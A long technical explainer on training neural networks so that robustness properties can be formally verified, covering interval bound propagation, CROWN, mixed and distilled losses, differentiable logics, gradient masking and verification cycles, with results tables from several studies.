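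The theorem also covers Q at only one input at a time. It applies to formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", including statements about finitely many items, such as the ten classes. It does not cover "for all x" over a continuous region, and that requirement is what makes a robustness property hard to satisfy. Capucci and colleagues leave "for all x" to the PGD search and call adding it to the logic the natural next step. The search returns the worst input it can find, so the loss there may be lower than the true maximum over the region. Training on a computed upper bound avoids this underestimate.

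## How can training make a property provable?

The loss at an input found by PGD is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can lower it while the true maximum stays high. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a digit classifier and a picture of an 8. With ε = 0.1, PGD found no misclassified image in 200 steps with ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found one that the network labelled a 2.

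Certified training minimizes an upper bound instead. At each training example, a program computes a number L̄ that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball:

L(θ, x_adv, y) ≤ max_{x ∈ B(x₀; ε)} L(θ, x, y) ≤ L̄(θ, x₀, y)

Here x_adv is the input that the search returns. If L̄ is small, the worst-case loss is also small, even if no one can find the worst input. With cross-entropy, L̄ below ln 2 (about 0.69) proves classification robustness at x₀, because the correct class then has a confidence above one half throughout the ball.

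Adversarial training rarely produces networks that a verifier can prove robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of ε = 2/255 (two of the 255 steps in a colour value). The adversarially trained network kept 73.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, but the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds for each. A network with certified training kept 70.7% accuracy against the same attacks, and the verifier proved robustness for 64.4%. Many of the adversarially trained network's answers may well be robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

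### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute an upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues developed into a practical training method for large networks. IBP replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. An interval from l to u has centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. At the input, the centre is x₀ and every radius is ε.

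Take a linear layer with weight matrix W and constants b. If input j moves by up to r_j, output i moves by up to |W_ij| · r_j, and in the worst case all these movements add up. The new centres and radii are therefore

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix with all minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The program repeats these steps up to the last layer and computes a lower bound on each margin, the correct class's score minus a rival's. It then computes the cross-entropy as if every margin were at its lower bound. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, far less than a 40-step attack, and gradient descent can follow the resulting loss.

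Suppose a network receives the input (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.1. Its two hidden units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the margin over the only other class is the second unit's output minus the first's.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| First hidden unit | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
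| Second hidden unit | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Both hidden units stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the correct class always scores highest. The interval bounds can't prove this because they allow a margin of 0.0. IBP bounds each unit separately, so it combines the lowest value of x₁ + x₂, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest value of x₁ − x₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6, even though both units receive the same x₁.

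The cross-entropy is 0.51 at the original input, 0.60 at the true worst input and 0.69 at the interval bound. Training can close the gap between the last two by changing the weights. For example, a network with the single hidden unit ReLU(x₂) and a margin of twice that unit gives the same output as the first network at every point in this ball, but its interval bounds on the margin are exact, at 0.2 to 0.6. IBP is much more useful in training than on a finished network because gradient descent tends to move the weights towards values that make the bounds tight.

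This also restricts what the network can learn. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most linear layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Even at a factor of 10, three linear layers separated by ReLUs that halve the width make an interval 250 times wider. Training has to suppress this growth, which leaves less freedom to fit the data and lowers standard accuracy.

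Starting with the full radius also makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the bounded one. In 2018 this gave a certified accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with 80.7% for the best earlier method.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Other methods track how units depend on one another. CROWN, for example, bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, then substitutes these bounds backwards until only the inputs remain. In the worked example, the terms in x₁ cancel and CROWN returns the exact range, 0.2 to 0.6. It approximates only at unstable ReLUs, whose input interval contains zero, because no straight line matches a ReLU on both sides of its bend.

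*On the Paradox of Certified Training* tests the expectation that tighter bounds train better networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bounds at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness by counting how many images each method could certify across a range of radii on a separate, ordinarily trained network. The table also shows whether the resulting training loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, and whether it is highly sensitive, meaning that it can curve sharply as the weights change.

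| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Loss can jump | Highly sensitive | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% |

The network trained with the loosest bounds performed best. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method's bounds are always tighter than another's, a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with the tighter method. hBox's bounds are always tighter than IBP's, so some set of weights must do at least as well with hBox as the best weights do with IBP, but gradient descent did not find it.

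They illustrate the jumps with a tiny network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a weight. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and IBP returns exactly 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either zero or the line x + w, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper bounding lines. As w rises past zero, CROWN switches from zero to x + w, and its lower bound on the output drops from 1 to 0. The gradient before the switch does not reflect this drop, so a training step can cross it and end in a worse region.

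The sensitivity comes from the line that DeepZ and CROWN place above an unstable ReLU. Its slope is u/(u − l), which depends on the weights of all earlier layers. These fractions compound over several layers, so the loss has many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods, but fixing one defect often made another worse, and no repaired version beat IBP.

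*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and fills in shallow minima. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, this smoothing raised the certified accuracy of CROWN training from 90.0% to 91.9% and lowered that of IBP training from 91.2% to 90.5%, so CROWN overtook IBP, as expected if the explanation is right.

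The evidence is weaker for large radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ordinary IBP training reached 25.7%, compared with 22.2% for CROWN with a gradient-free version of smoothing. That version explores only a few directions at a time, so the lower result may reflect a poor search. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether the paradox has further causes.

CROWN also requires too much computation to train the largest networks in this field. With smoothing, it reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 in a network with 1.25 million parameters, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method. That method reached 63.2% in a 17-million-parameter network, which was too large for CROWN training.

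### Losses between the two bounds

The competing method belongs to a family that combines a search with interval bounds. Müller and colleagues introduced an early member, SABR, which computes interval bounds for only a small box inside the ε-ball:

1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and set the small box's radius to τ = λε.
2. Run PGD to find an input with a high loss.
3. Move this input towards x₀, if necessary, until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ε-ball.
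4. Propagate the small box through the network and train on the resulting loss.

In the worked example, the worst inputs have x₂ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the small box has radius 0.05 and its centre moves to (0.5, 0.15). Its interval bounds give a lowest margin of 0.1, halfway between the true minimum of 0.2 and the interval bound of 0.0 for the full box.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that simpler mixtures work as well. Their method MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

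(1 − α) · L(θ, x_adv, y) + α · L̄(θ, x₀, y)

A variant called CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss. In the example with α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the losses of 0.598 and 0.693 to get 0.646. CC-IBP averages the margins of 0.2 and 0.0 to get 0.1, where the loss is 0.644.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if raising a single parameter α from 0 to 1 increases the loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the bounded loss. SABR also meets this definition, with λ as the parameter. They argue that this flexibility matters more than the exact formula.

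They also found that the value of α that best approximates the true worst-case loss does not necessarily produce the best network. This makes sense because the aim is a network that can be verified after training. A stronger verifier can work with looser intervals, so α can be smaller, which usually gives higher standard accuracy.

Mixed losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss over the ε-ball. SABR covers only a small box within the ball, and averaging an upper bound with the adversarial loss can bring the total below the true maximum. A low mixed loss therefore doesn't prove the property, so proving it requires running a verifier after training.

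### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher, and choose an adversarially trained network as the teacher. Such networks are more accurate than certified ones, so the student might gain accuracy while its robustness remains provable.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the teacher's and student's features, the numbers that enter each network's last layer. It adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the distance between the teacher's features on the unaltered image and the student's features in the ε-ball. The penalty mixes the student's features at the attacked image with interval bounds on them. Averaged over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At ε = 8/255, the change in certified accuracy was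 within the variation between runs.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the networks' output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimizes

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x₀ ‖ student at x_adv) + α · L̄(θ, x₀, y)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This changes the target of the adversarial part. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, without limit. If the teacher is 90% confident in a 7 and 5% confident in a 1, the student's best margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that such a finite target makes training smoother.

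The table gives certified accuracies from their comparison. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

| Data set | ε | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.37% | – | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.90% | – | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 64.60% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 35.52% | 35.84% |
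| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 27.88% | 28.19% |

The large gains came from mixing the two kinds of loss, and only at the small radii on colour photographs. Distillation adds less than one percentage point in every case. Better settings can improve results more than distillation does. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gained about two points on TinyImageNet just by retuning MTL-IBP.

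Melis and colleagues also report a 5.4-point lead over CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 when both methods use the same teacher and settings. CC-Dist reached 59.8% in that test, compared with the 64.4% that De Palma obtained with it, so the choice of teacher and settings probably explains much of the lead. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow it.

At ε = 8/255, SortNet reached 40.4%, better than any method in the table. It takes a different approach, using an architecture that ensures the output never moves farther than the input. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

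### Which properties can these methods handle?

Most of this work concerns classification robustness in an ε-ball, but IBP is more general. Each input variable can have its own radius, so IBP can handle the box-shaped input regions in the ACAS Xu properties. Gowal and colleagues state the output requirement as a linear inequality, which covers any comparison between two scores. IBP can also handle standard robustness, because its intervals limit how far each output can move.

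A requirement with "or", such as property 2 of ACAS Xu, is harder to prove. Interval bounds prove it easily if the same advisory scores higher than "clear of conflict" throughout the box. If different advisories score higher in different parts of the box, the program has to divide the box and prove each part separately.

Researchers in control engineering already train networks this way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for a leading verifier, trains networks to keep a chosen function g(x; θ) above zero for every x in a region. The verifier computes a lower bound on g, training raises that bound, and the program subdivides any part of the region where the bound stays below zero. For a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

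*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to systems with random disturbances. It trains a function as a certificate that the system will reach its target and avoid unsafe states with at least a given probability. The method divides the state space into cells and bounds the violation in each one, so a loss of zero guarantees that the certificate is valid, whereas in DL2 it guarantees the property only at the inputs the search has examined. However, the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, which rules out such grids for images.

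*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) concludes that certified training gives stronger guarantees than differentiable logics but usually handles a narrower range of properties. The two can in principle be combined. In DL2 and QLL, the loss of an "and" or an "or" never falls when the loss of one part rises. An engineer could therefore compute an upper bound on the loss of each comparison, insert these bounds into the translated formula, and get an upper bound on the loss of the whole property. This bound may be loose, because it assumes that every comparison is at its worst at the same input.

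### How a verifier checks the result, and how far it reaches

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on every margin. If all the bounds are positive, it has proved the property. If an attack finds a violation, it has refuted the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again on each.

Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 is enough to prove the property in the worked example. When x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5, one hidden unit lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and the other between 0.5 and 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.1. The margin is also at least 0.1 when x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6. An image has too many pixels to split this way, so verifiers usually split an unstable ReLU into two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it passes its input through.

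Each split can double the number of cases. Kaulen and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks offered the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy.

A proof usually applies to an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round their results, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found violations in the rounded versions of networks that had passed verification.

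The standard network in these experiments has seven layers and, for colour photographs, about 17 million parameters. The largest data set is a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained the first provably robust network for this task, with a certified accuracy of 6.1% at ε = 1/255. Certified accuracy at this radius rose to 9.5% in 2022 and to 14.1% in 2026 with De Palma's distillation. The distilled network's accuracy under attack was 18.4%, so its true robust accuracy is between 14.1% and 18.4%. De Palma and colleagues also cite an adversarially trained network that had 57.7% accuracy on full-size ImageNet images against attacks with four times the radius, but that accuracy is not certified.

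## Does a network trained on a property really satisfy it?

A network trained on a property often does not satisfy it, and repeating the attack used in training may not reveal this. Suppose an engineer trains a digit classifier on the worst inputs that PGD finds in each ε-ball, then runs PGD on fresh test images and finds almost no violations. The network may be robust, or PGD may be failing to find the violations that remain.

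When a search finds no violations, the network may satisfy the property, or the search may have got stuck. A proof can distinguish these cases because it covers every input in the region around an image. Testing on images outside the training set shows whether the result carries over to them, but a search that gets stuck around training images will probably get stuck around test images for the same reason.

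### Attack and proof compared

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* compares seven logics using both attacks and proofs: DL2, STL, QLL and four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager). Thomas Flinkow and three co-authors trained small image classifiers for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with the same settings for every logic. They ran each experiment five times with different random numbers.

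They then tested each network with random samples, an attack using the same logic as its training, and an attack using QLL. Finally, they ran the verifier Marabou for up to 30 seconds on each image in a random subset of the test set. The table shows the averages for classification robustness on MNIST with ε = 0.2. "Refuted" is the share for which the verifier found a violation, calculated by subtracting the proved and undecided shares from 100%.

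| Trained with | Holds on random samples | Survives its own logic's attack | Survives the QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| STL | 85.0% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 30.0% |

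The Gödel networks perform best in the table against their own attacks, and the QLL networks perform worst. The verifier reversed this order, proving the property for none of the images on the Gödel networks and for 46.0% on the QLL networks. The other three fuzzy logics gave almost the same results as Gödel.

The result for QLL is still far from full conformance. The verifier refuted the property for about a quarter of the images and reached no verdict on another 30.0%, so the share that satisfies it could be from 46% to 76%. At half the radius, the verifier proved the property for 88.2% of the images.

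A second experiment used pictures of clothes and shoes from the Fashion-MNIST data set, with ε = 0.1. The property requires the correct class to score higher than every class in the opposite group, so a network may confuse a shirt with a coat but not with a sandal. The DL2 networks survived 99.8% of their own attacks, but the verifier proved the property for only 31.0% of the images. The best QLL setting survived 99.4%, and the verifier proved 97.4%. The verifier refuted the property for 32.4% of the images with DL2 and 0.6% with QLL, so QLL training reduced actual violations as well as making the property easier to prove.

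These experiments have several weaknesses. The networks are small, with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) of 4 and 8 filters, and two further layers. Flinkow and his co-authors call their experiments purely demonstrative. They also designed QLL and used it for the second attack, so they didn't test the QLL networks with an attack that used a different loss. The independent evidence for those networks comes from the verifier.

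Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of the proved share on MNIST was 23.2 percentage points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. For DL2, a spread that large around an average of only 10.4% means that one of the five networks reached at least 46%, and so did as well as the average QLL run, while the other four averaged less than 2%.

The comparison also lacks a network trained with ordinary adversarial training. For classification robustness, QLL at hardness 1 gives the same loss as adversarial training, and the QLL networks in the table used hardness 5. The MNIST result is good evidence that training with the other logics works badly for this property, but it doesn't show that QLL improves on adversarial training.

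*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) checked properties only on the images themselves, without an ε-ball, an attack or a verifier. Under one property, a network that considers a class plausible must rank a similar class above a dissimilar one. On CIFAR-10, this held for 48.7% of the images with ordinary training, 52.2% with DL2 and up to 90.7% with a fuzzy logic. In the 2026 MNIST experiment, which required its property to hold throughout a region, DL2 did better than every fuzzy logic. The properties differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but success on individual images does not predict success in the regions around them.

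### Why the attack finds nothing

The DL2 and fuzzy losses, as noted earlier, are flat where a property holds, which leaves an attack with no slope to follow.

In the earlier example, the correct class scores 2.0 and the other two classes score 1.9 and 1.0, so the property holds by a margin of 0.1. If each well-chosen step of the attack could raise the 1.9 score by 0.04 without changing the others, three steps would bring that score to 2.02 and violate the property.

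The DL2 loss is flat at the starting point, so PGD returns the starting image unchanged after 20 steps, and the engineer records a success. The full QLL loss also compares the correct class with itself. At hardness 5, it still has a slope of about 0.38 with respect to the nearer rival's score, so a search using it can reach the violation.

The Gödel networks fit this explanation. The Gödel attack found no violation for 94.7% of the images, nearly the same as the 95.3% of random samples on which the property held. The attack starts at a random point and hardly moves when the loss is flat. On the same networks, the QLL attack found a violation for 99.7% of the images.

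A flat loss weakens training too, because inputs that already satisfy the property add nothing to the parameter update. In an experiment with photographs of dice, this seems to have left the logical loss with no effect at all. The property forbids a network from reporting two opposite faces of a die at once, since no camera can see both. The networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic had the same average accuracy and verification results, to the last published digit, as the networks trained without logic. They withstood 95.0% and 97.4% of their own attacks, but the verifier refuted the property for 82.0% of the images.

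Strong classification robustness tests flatness more cleanly because it is a single comparison, with no "and" or "or". In this experiment, it required the correct class's raw score to stay above a threshold. For this property, the STL and QLL losses are identical, and DL2's differs only in its cut-off at zero. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, all three kinds of network withstood all of their own attacks. The verifier proved the property for 93.4% of the images with STL or QLL, but only 24.2% with DL2.

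However, a network can satisfy this property by adding a large enough constant to all ten scores, which lifts the correct class's score above the threshold without changing the label or the softmax confidences. On Fashion-MNIST, the verifier proved the property for 99.0% of the images with QLL, although the networks classified only 86.7% of the unaltered images correctly. The experiment shows that removing the cut-off helps a network satisfy the formula, but not that it makes the network's labels more stable.

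### Gradient masking

Researchers on adversarial training met the same problem years earlier and called it gradient masking, in which a network resists attacks because its gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces it to rounding. Networks trained on voting data were often so confident that their two outputs were rounded to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is the confidence in that class minus 1, so it becomes exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once one score exceeds the other by about 17. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem.

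Masking can also arise in a standard training method. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a penalty for any difference between a network's outputs on the original and the altered image. This is close to property-driven training for standard robustness. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared two runs that differed only in their random numbers.

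| Measure | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

An engineer choosing between these networks by standard accuracy and PGD would pick the masked one, which has only half the other's robust accuracy under the strongest test.

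AutoAttack, published in 2020, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly edits square patches of the image and keeps the edits that help the attack, so it needs no gradients. *ZeroGrad* (2021) notes that many earlier defences had much lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than under the attacks then in common use.

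Square Attack uses less information than PGD, so it should normally succeed less often. When it succeeds much more often, as in the masked run, the gradients are probably misleading.

In 2022, *Guidance Through Surrogate* reported that TRADES did not suffer from masking. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this depends on the training settings. With the penalty's weight set to 3, masking appeared in all ten runs that used batches of 128 images, in seven of ten with batches of 256, and in none with batches of 512. A method that withstands a strong attack in one set-up may therefore need retesting after a change that seems unrelated to robustness.

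### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a more sudden failure. It mostly affects adversarial training with a single-step attack such as FGSM, which engineers use because it needs far less computation than PGD. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD falling to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting the FGSM step from a random point can prevent this collapse, and many other remedies followed.

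*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes such a collapse. In FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network kept resisting the FGSM attack used in training. Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these saved versions, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, but accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

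To see why training didn't correct the fault, Pan moved the weights in small steps along a straight line from a robust version of the network to the collapsed one. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the line, but the network lost 69 to 77% of its robust accuracy. The training attack no longer produced harmful inputs, so the method was in effect training on unaltered images, and gradient descent did almost nothing to move the weights back toward the robust version.

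A slightly stronger attack did not reveal the collapse either. The network's accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD, although ten steps were enough to defeat it. Testing with only a few more steps than in training can therefore overstate a network's robustness.

Pan's remedy relies on a separate test. During training, the program keeps a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images. If this accuracy falls too far below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this guard, and none did with it. The guard works only if the training method keeps the averaged weights robust, and Pan reports that it fails with plain FGSM training.

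### Training on a stronger property

Casadio and colleagues asked whether training a network on a stronger property makes a weaker one easier to prove. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on Fashion-MNIST and on ten classes of German traffic signs, then ran Marabou on the test images. The table gives the share of images for which Marabou proved each property.

| Data set and property proved | Ordinary training | Trained on strong classification robustness | Trained on standard robustness | Trained on Lipschitz robustness |
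|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST: standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST: Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs: classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs: standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
| Traffic signs: Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When training was ordinary, the verifier proved each property for at most 1.5% of the images. Random sampling did not reveal this, since standard robustness held on every sample and strong classification robustness held on more than 98%.

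Training on Lipschitz robustness made standard robustness provable for almost all images, far more than training on standard robustness itself did, although Lipschitz robustness could not be proved for any image. This is consistent with Lipschitz robustness being the stricter property, since a network that comes close to satisfying it can easily satisfy standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues recommend training on a stronger property than the one to be proved.

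The recommendation has less support for the other pair. Strong classification robustness implies plain classification robustness, but training on it raised the proved share only from 1.5% to 2.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.5% to 1.0% on traffic signs. Lipschitz training did better on both data sets, although the Lipschitz property used neither implies classification robustness nor follows from it, so logical strength is not the only thing that affects the results. A loss that limits how fast the output changes may be easier to train on, or may produce networks that are easier to verify.

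The 100.0% is also weak evidence that the labels are stable. These networks output raw scores between −100 and 100, and standard robustness allowed the scores to change by up to 10. Dividing every score by ten leaves all labels the same but makes every change ten times smaller, so a network can satisfy this property partly by producing smaller scores. The verifier could guarantee the label for only 34.0% of the clothing images and 4.5% of the traffic signs.

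The search used in training mattered too. Casadio and colleagues also trained networks on images altered at random rather than by an attack. The small networks trained this way resisted attacks even less well than those with ordinary training. An 18-layer network benefited from the random alterations but still did worse than networks trained with an attack or a logical loss.

### The continuous verification cycle

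These experiments follow a procedure that researchers call the continuous verification cycle:

1. Write the property once, as a formal specification.
2. Translate it into a loss and train the network.
3. Translate the same specification into questions for a verifier.
4. If the verifier proves the property, stop. Otherwise, retrain the network and verify it again.

Verification is slow, so Casadio and colleagues recommend using attacks to tune training and saving the verifier for confirmation. For the small networks in the 2026 comparison, training took less than four days in total, and verification took almost nine.

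Engineers often write the property separately for the training program and the verifier, and small differences between the two versions can go unnoticed. Cordeiro and colleagues point to published cases in which the two did not match, even for simple robustness properties. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) present a language that prevents such mismatches by generating both versions from a single specification. They used a proof assistant to prove that the loss and the verifier's queries express the same property. A network trained this way may still violate its specification, and they call guaranteeing that a trained network satisfies its specification an open problem.

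A proof that a network satisfies the property it was trained on is not circular, because the proof covers every input in the region and the network can't pass by adapting to a few of them. The evaluation becomes circular when the final test repeats the search used in training. The stronger objection is that neither the loss nor the verifier can show that the property was worth satisfying.

The main example from Daggitt and colleagues shows how a separate proof can answer this objection. A simulated car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. At each time step, a small network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the middle of the road, and returns a change c(x, y) in the car's sideways velocity. The property requires that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle,

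|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

If the car kept moving as before, its next position would be about x + (x − y), or 2x − y. The property requires the network's correction to bring this position to within 1.25 metres of the middle. Each reading may be off by up to 0.25 metres, which adds at most 0.75 metres of error to 2x − y, and a change in the wind adds at most 1 metre. Together with the 1.25 metres, these total less than 3 metres, so the car stays on the road.

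Daggitt and colleagues proved this argument for any controller with the property, and the verifier proved that their network has it. Together, the proofs show that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind and the sensor stay within the assumed limits. The researchers call the car a toy example and say the approach is hard to apply to vision and language, which lack clear criteria of correctness. For an image classifier, no similar argument shows that an ε-ball of a given radius is enough, and a network with a perfect score can still fail on a rotation or lighting change that the property does not cover.

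The cycle also has practical limits. The engineer can train on a violation that the verifier finds, but an undecided case provides nothing to train on. The engineer can then give the verifier more time, change the loss, or use certified training, which makes proofs easier. Each image also gets an all-or-nothing verdict. Capucci and colleagues object that two almost identical networks can receive opposite verdicts if one stays just within the limit and the other just exceeds it. A low proved share therefore doesn't show how serious the violations are, and engineers should also report their size.

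Repeated retraining can also overfit the network to the images used for verification. Suppose an engineer verifies 500 images, retrains on the violations, and repeats this until all 500 pass. This proves the property only for the regions around those 500 images. To estimate how often the verifier can prove the property for new images, the engineer needs a random sample of images not used in this process. If the verifier proves the property for all 300 images in such a sample, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail to do so for less than 1% of similar images.

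### Which checks are independent of the training?

Many networks are too large to verify, so engineers have to rely on attacks. The most useful change is then to attack with a different loss. This reduced the Gödel networks' apparent robustness from 94.7% to 0.3% and required no new software.

Another check is to attack the network without using its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA, which estimates the slope by comparing the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby inputs. SPSA was weaker than PGD against every model except one, which suggests that only that model masked its gradients.

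Engineers can also test the attack. If a network still seems robust at a radius large enough to turn every image the same grey, the attack is flawed. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this idea to defences that compress an image before classifying it. One defence withstood 400 steps of PGD at a large radius, so the researchers replaced its gradient with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, which showed that the real gradient carried little useful information.

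Even where a proof is possible, the verifier can contain errors. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend proof certificates, which Marabou can already produce. The verifier records each step of its argument, and a much simpler program checks the record. The proof must also be about the network in use. Engineers usually convert a network to a standard file format before verification, and an error in the conversion would make the proof apply to a different network. Retraining the network after the proof has the same effect. Vehicle guards against later changes by storing a digital fingerprint of the verified file, so a program that relies on the proof rejects the proof if the file has changed.

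## What does training for robustness cost?

Training a network to satisfy a robustness property usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. Flinkow and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy on MNIST with a small classifier. The property was standard robustness, which required that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changed by up to 0.3.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Errors in 10,000 test images | Holds on random samples | Survives attack |
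|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 70 | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| DL2 | 96.96% | 304 | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Fuzzy logic | 86.27% | 1,373 | 99.15% | 92.18% |

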